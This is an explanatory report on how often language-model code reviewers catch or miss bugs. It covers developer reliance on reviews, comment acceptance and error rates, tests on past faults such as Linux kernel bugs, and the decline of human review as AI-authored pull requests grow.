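The students had reassured themselves with a few passing tests. A model review that reports no problems could reassure people in much the same way. One developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would ignore other issues, assuming "the bot would have written it".

The effect of such reliance depends on how many bugs the model finds. Suppose people alone catch 50% of the bugs, but with a model's review they stop looking and only act on its correct comments. They then catch fewer bugs than before if the model finds 42%, and more if it finds 70%. In the second case, nobody checks for the remaining 30%, and a team might not notice that people have stopped looking because its overall results have improved.

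In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who received the staged perfect reviews added an average of 5.6 issues of their own and took no less time than developers working alone. This offers some reassurance that developers keep looking for problems when they are given a review. But these reviews all reported problems, and a reviewer may respond differently to a review that reports none.

One of GPT-4's reviews in the experiment reported no issues in the Python stopwatch, which contained four planted ones. The researchers do not give separate results for the developers who received this review. There were probably only about two of them, since the 24 GPT-4-assisted reviews were spread over twelve programs, and that is too few to show an effect.

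The eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) offers indirect evidence that a label can change how people review code. Twelve participants (37.5%) applied different criteria to code labeled as written by a language model. One test manager expected fewer logical errors in such code and paid it little attention unless they had extra time, by their own account. Participants who trusted AI less checked the logic more closely. The label described the code's author, not its reviewer, but telling people that a model approved the code might also affect them differently depending on how much they trust models.

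Too many false alarms could lead people to ignore the model. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a developer described becoming so used to false warnings that real issues went unnoticed. A reviewer in this position would gain little from a correct comment, but might still assume the code was safe when a tool that usually gives many warnings gave none.

These are opinions and indirect results. A direct test would give people faulty programs, show a random subset of the people a model review that reported no bugs, and compare how many bugs each group caught. It would also need correct programs, to check whether a clean review reduces false rejections. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists controlled studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automatic system too much, among the research needed on reviewing AI-written pull requests.

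## What is known from code reviewers in daily use

Companies that run model reviewers every day mostly report how often developers act on the comments, and some report how often the comments are wrong. Very few know how many bugs get past the reviewer, because nobody has a list of the bugs in working software.

A reviewer can do well on the first two measures but badly on the third. On CR-Bench-v2, for example, the judges rated most of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but it found few of the known bugs.

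### How often developers act on comments

*Automated Code Review In Practice* covers 4,335 pull requests from three projects at Beko, a home appliance maker. A bot running a GPT-4 model reviewed 1,568 of them. Developers had to label the bot's comments on their own pull requests. They chose "Resolved" if they had implemented the suggestion, "Won't fix" if the comment was faulty or impossible to implement, and "Closed" if they had left it for some other reason.

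Authors marked 73.8% of 1,408 comments as resolved and 21.3% as "Won't fix". They marked 55% as resolved on one project and 90% on another.

Authors couldn't close a pull request until they had dealt with the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have chosen "Resolved" for comments they had ignored. The commit counts give some reason to suspect this. Authors marked about 1,040 comments as resolved, but the researchers counted only 157 commits after comments from the bot or a person. The bot wrote an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, so even if each commit had addressed every comment on a typical pull request, the commits would account for only a little over half of the resolved comments.

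Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers changed the code after 52.7% of the comments made by the company's language-model code reviewer. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the coding agent Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

The researchers conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code. The lower rate could mean that its comments on that code are slightly worse, or that people put less effort into code they didn't write. Neither rate covers the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comment.

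A code change made in response to a review comment also doesn't prove that the comment identified a bug. Imbue (2026) ran the reviewer Vet on 15 changes that already passed all their tests, and Vet raised issues on eight. Six of the issues were requests for more tests, and two concerned real problems or possible edge cases. After a fixer acted on the comments, one of the working programs failed. By Beko's definition, the comment that led to the failure would count as resolved.

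### How often comments are wrong

Beko's 21.3% includes sound suggestions that authors couldn't implement and leaves out wrong ones that they followed, so it is not an error rate. Some of the 22 developers who answered a survey complained about suggestions outside the scope of the task. One wrote, "Sometimes the mistakes it thinks it finds are not mistakes at all." Another complained that every fix triggered a new review and that the later comments were often redundant. Still, 14 of the 22 thought the bot had slightly improved the code.

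Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the company's own reviewer, a team of agents that search for bugs in parallel and then check one another's findings. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure excludes any wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking. According to Anthropic's customer documentation, developers can rate a finding with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they don't have to. The launch post does not explain whether Anthropic's engineers used the same buttons.

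Suppose a reviewer makes 1,000 findings, engineers rate 100 of them, and they mark nine as wrong. That is 0.9% of all findings but 9% of the rated ones. OpenAI counts only comments that received a reaction when it reports that over 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments are positive, so the two companies' figures can't be compared. People who react also may not be typical of those who read the comments.

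Checking every comment in a sample would avoid this problem. OpenAI did this before deployment by having people assess reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for review, made fewer comments that they judged incorrect or unimportant than GPT-5 did when given only the diff.

Review comments take time to read, whether they are correct, wrong or trivial. After Beko introduced the bot, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, but the three projects differed a lot.

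| Beko project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 06 min | 3 h 07 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The researchers compared different periods, so holidays or a change in the work could explain some of the difference. On the second project, the bot may have saved people time by finding the problems they would have raised, or people may have stopped looking. The number of human comments would fall in either case.

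### Why the number of missed bugs is seldom known

To calculate the share of bugs a reviewer misses, a company has to know how many the reviewer caught and how many got through. Suppose a reviewer's comments lead to fixes for 60 real bugs in a quarter, and users later run into 20 bugs in code it had approved. The reviewer appears to have missed 25% of the bugs. If the same code contains 40 more bugs that nobody has noticed, the reviewer actually missed 50%.

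Even the first two counts require someone to confirm that each of the 60 comments described a real bug and to trace each of the 20 failures to the change that caused it.

Most companies don't seem to track the defects that reach production. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, with funding from the code review vendor CodeRabbit. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 22% said their organisations track these defects, fewer than the 30% whose organisations track how many tokens their AI tools use. Another 24% said their organisations track no review metrics at all.

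Companies that sell code reviewers publish little about how well they perform in daily use. After Anthropic introduced its reviewer, the share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer reported problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Anthropic does not say how often the reviewer misses bugs, so it is unclear how many of the pull requests in which it reported nothing contain them.

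OpenAI measured recall on known bugs in its own code. Trębacz and colleagues took problems that an earlier model reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, then tested how many a newer reviewer found. The newer reviewer found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to reason. But the test set contains only problems that the earlier reviewer caught, so it can't show whether both models tend to miss the same kinds of bug.

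Trębacz and colleagues also mention that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, but they give no figures.

### Testing reviewers on changes that caused faults

A company can estimate how often its reviewer misses bugs by running the reviewer on old changes that later turned out to be faulty. The largest such test uses changes to the Linux kernel. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a line beginning "Fixes:" that names the commit that caused it. These lines are usually more reliable than `git blame` for finding that commit, because someone who understood the bug wrote them.

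In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) tested Sashiko, a review system he and colleagues at Google had built. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro and examines each change in several stages. Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs with "Fixes:" lines, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier.

Gushchin points out that human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, but his selection method guaranteed this. The same applies to the CRBugBench bugs that were found after the merge. The result for Sashiko is good evidence only that it can add to human review.

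The 53% is more impressive because Gushchin did not filter the set, which includes build failures and performance problems that may be impossible to spot by reading the code. But his team was improving the prompts during the same months. If they used these bugs to guide the changes, the score on new bugs would be lower. He does not report how he matched comments to bugs or how many other comments Sashiko made.

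He found false alarms much harder to measure. From reading Sashiko's reviews, he thinks they are rarely completely wrong but sometimes nitpicky. He asks for a vetted set of commits with no faults, which would show how often the system flags good code.

Two companies ran similar tests on faults that had disrupted their services. In one, Anthropic concluded that an automatic Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service (*When AI builds itself*, 2026, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links).

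According to OpenAI, engineers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested Codex by rebuilding the pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and running it on each. *AI Code Review at Scale* adds that they then asked the people responsible for each incident whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes for about 22% of the incidents, according to PulseAugur's *Datadog uses OpenAI's Codex for system-level code reviews to prevent incidents*, a machine-written summary that may have the figure wrong.

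| Reviewer | Past faults | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko | 1,000 Linux kernel bugs | 53% |
| Claude | bugs behind claude.ai incidents | about a third |
| Codex at Datadog | past incidents | about 22% |

These figures can't be used to rank the reviewers, because the bugs and the standards for counting a catch were different. Datadog counted a comment only if it would have helped prevent the incident, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the bug. But the people who judged this already knew what had gone wrong, which can make a vague warning seem more useful than it would have been at the time.

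Developers also have to act on a reviewer's comments for those comments to prevent bugs. If a reviewer flags a third of the dangerous bugs and developers fix only half of those, it prevents about a sixth of them. Developers presumably act on warnings about serious bugs more often than on the average comment, so the loss from ignored comments should be smaller than in this example.

### A bug that passed every check

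In March 2026, Anthropic shipped a faulty change to Claude Code, its coding agent. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to save money. It went on deleting it at every later turn. This made-up function has a bug with the same effect:

```python
def prepare_request(session):
    if session.idle_minutes > 60:
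        session.clear_old = True
    if session.clear_old:
        session.drop_old_reasoning()
        # missing: session.clear_old = False
    return session.messages
```

Suppose a user returns after two hours. The function sets `clear_old` to true and drops the old reasoning, as it should. When the user sends another message a minute later, `clear_old` is still true, so the function wrongly drops the reasoning again. A test that sends only one message after a long break would pass.

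Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a real buggy change that passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic's own staff also used it without catching the bug. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most of their sessions.

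Anthropic then ran its reviewer on the faulty pull requests again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. The bug involved the interaction between Claude Code and other Anthropic software, so a reviewer with only one repository may have lacked the necessary evidence. Anthropic responded by letting its reviewer read additional repositories.

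This is a single bug, and Anthropic does not report how many times it ran each model or what else the reviews contained. Still, an approval rate or a thumbs-up count would have revealed little here, because the faulty change would have looked like any other that passed review.

### How far models now check models

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Many of these reviews may be shallow, since 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

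Of the respondents, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what a review tool flags. This check guards against hallucinated bugs but not missed ones.

Using the same agent to write and review code may be less dangerous than it sounds, since the experiments on self-review found only weak evidence that models are especially likely to miss their own bugs. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most low-risk changes at his company merge without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the right to skip human review until their record improves.

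*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The firm reached it ten months later, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
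|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

If 90% of the pull requests were AI-authored and 84% had an AI review, then models both wrote and reviewed at least 74% of them.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. If the percentages in the table start from the same months as the volume figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. A silent approval can follow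 a careful reading, but reviewers seem unlikely to have read twice as many changes, and larger ones, with the same care.

Open-source projects seem to have moved toward more human review of code written by agents. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests.

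These trends depend a lot on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations on GitHub, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

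### What practitioners think

To explain the trends, Agarwal and colleagues collected practitioners' engineering blogs and Reddit discussions, drew a sample of 3,100 documents, and used a language model to label the claims in them. They then worked out by hand how the claims fit together.

Some practitioners see human review as the new bottleneck, and some think models can take it over. Others worry that developers will stop understanding their own software, since reviewing a colleague's code is one way to learn how it works. The researchers mainly argue that whether coding agents improve or damage a project depends largely on review. A team with experienced reviewers and a sensible process can benefit from the same agent that harms another team.

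They offer this as a theory to test. The documents record what people argue, not what happened on their projects. Some of the writers sell review tools, and some may have had a model write their posts. Enthusiasts and people who have had a recent disaster are also more likely to post.

### Longer reviews and flat revert rates

A Harvard working paper, using data from more than 700 companies, found that "review time" rose by 49% at firms using coding agents. According to Cross (2026), in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, this is the time from opening a pull request to merging it. It includes waiting for a reviewer and making corrections, so people did not necessarily spend 49% longer reading. Formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%, which could mean that the code was worse or that reviewers had become stricter.

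*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. More rounds might catch more bugs, but that can't be confirmed from these counts.

Researchers often look at reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, to see whether more bugs got through. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review declined. LeadDev reports that a University of Chicago study of the coding tool Cursor also found no significant rise in short-run reverts, although companies that made Cursor's agent the default merged 39% more pull requests.

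Flat revert rates are reassuring about one kind of failure. If a change breaks a service within minutes, the quickest remedy is often to undo it, and a flood of such changes would probably show up. Subtler bugs may never cause a revert:

- Somebody has to notice the bug first. The `prepare_request` function causes no crash, and a user might just think that the model is having a bad day.
- Developers often fix a bug with a new change. If other code already depends on the faulty change, undoing it may break more than it repairs.
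- The share can fall while the number rises. At He and colleagues' company, reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. A team that began with 20 reverts in 1,000 pull requests would end with 28 in 1,800, and its revert rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%.

He and colleagues looked for later bug fixes. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-authored pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. This check misses fixes by other people and bugs that are found after two weeks. The researchers had no record of which files each fix changed, so they call the result suggestive.

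Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Without the company's bug reports, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, similarly found that customers who used more AI had a larger share of bug fixes, but no comparable rise in reverts. It also leaves open whether AI was causing the bugs or helping to fix them.

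A survey by New Relic, another seller of monitoring software, suggests that more bugs are reaching production. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, technology leaders rated AI-generated code as better than their own engineers' code when it arrived for review, but also reported more production incidents over the past year. New Relic benefits if companies worry about production failures, and the rise in incidents could result from shipping more code. He and colleagues had no incident records to compare with such reports, and they interpret their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.
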